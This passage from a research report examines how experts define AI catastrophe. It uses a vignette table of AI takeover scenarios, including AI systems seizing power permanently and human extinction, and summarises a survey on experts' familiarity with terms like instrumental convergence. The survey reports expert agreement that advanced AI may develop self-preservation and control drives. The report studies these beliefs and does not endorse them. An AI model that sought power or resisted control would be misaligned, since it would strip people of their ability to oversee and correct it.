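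| Vignette | Expert 1's label | Expert 2's label | Expert 2's prediction for Expert 1 | Prediction after they talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. AI systems seize power forever, but people live comfortably | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| B. As in A, but half of humanity dies | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| C. As in A, but people regain power after 30 years | No | No | No | Yes |
| D. As in A, but the systems hand power to a few families | No | No | No | No |
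| E. As in A, but voters give the systems power | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| F. As in A, but everyone dies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Correct predictions | | | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

At first, Expert 2 assumes that Expert 1 shares the narrow definition, and still gets half the answers right. Researchers should therefore compare the score with what people would get by assuming the other expert's labels match their own. The most informative vignettes are the three on which the experts differ (A, B and E), where Expert 2 goes from no correct predictions to three.

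The remaining mistake is useful too. Expert 2 now knows that Expert 1 counts a loss of power to AI, but still doesn't know that the loss has to be permanent. A summary of Expert 1's arguments might never have revealed this misunderstanding.

A perfect score may be impossible. If Expert 1 mislabels a tenth of the vignettes by accident, someone who knows Expert 1's definition perfectly will still get only about 90% right.

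A high score also doesn't mean that the experts agree. Expert 2 could predict every label correctly and still think that only extinction should count. They would then have a definitional disagreement that both know about. If the score is low, Expert 2 is likely to misinterpret Expert 1's forecasts, for example by mistaking a probability of losing control for a probability of extinction. So the score alone can't give the definitional share.

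### Experts who don't know the term

Some experts can't restate a position because they don't know the vocabulary. Field asked the 111 AI experts in his survey to rate how well they knew several terms on a five-point scale. He found that 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. The figure was 58% for "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than people, and 33% for "the AI alignment problem".

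Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew the term well or fairly well.

These answers point to a problem that the other methods could overlook, which is that an expert who seems to define a term differently may not know it at all. An expert who has never heard of instrumental convergence may guess its meaning from the words, and researchers couldn't tell that guess from an informed answer in a survey. They should ask about familiarity first, or describe the idea without using the term.

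People can also know an idea without knowing its name. In the same survey, 51% agreed that self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Respondents rated their own knowledge, so two people who both claimed to know a term well may have had different definitions in mind.

Experts who knew the safety terms tended to be more worried. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests some skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But the survey can't show that learning the terms makes people worried. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety, and safety researchers, who made up 9% of the sample, both know the terms and tend to be concerned. The correlations are also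 modest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variance. About 10% of the people Field contacted responded, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject.

Field also ran a small experiment in which respondents read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions hardly changed, whichever text people read. A few minutes of reading may be too little to change opinions, but eight weeks of discussion also barely changed the skeptics' median forecast in the institute's study. As a group, those skeptics could list instrumental convergence among the other side's best arguments.
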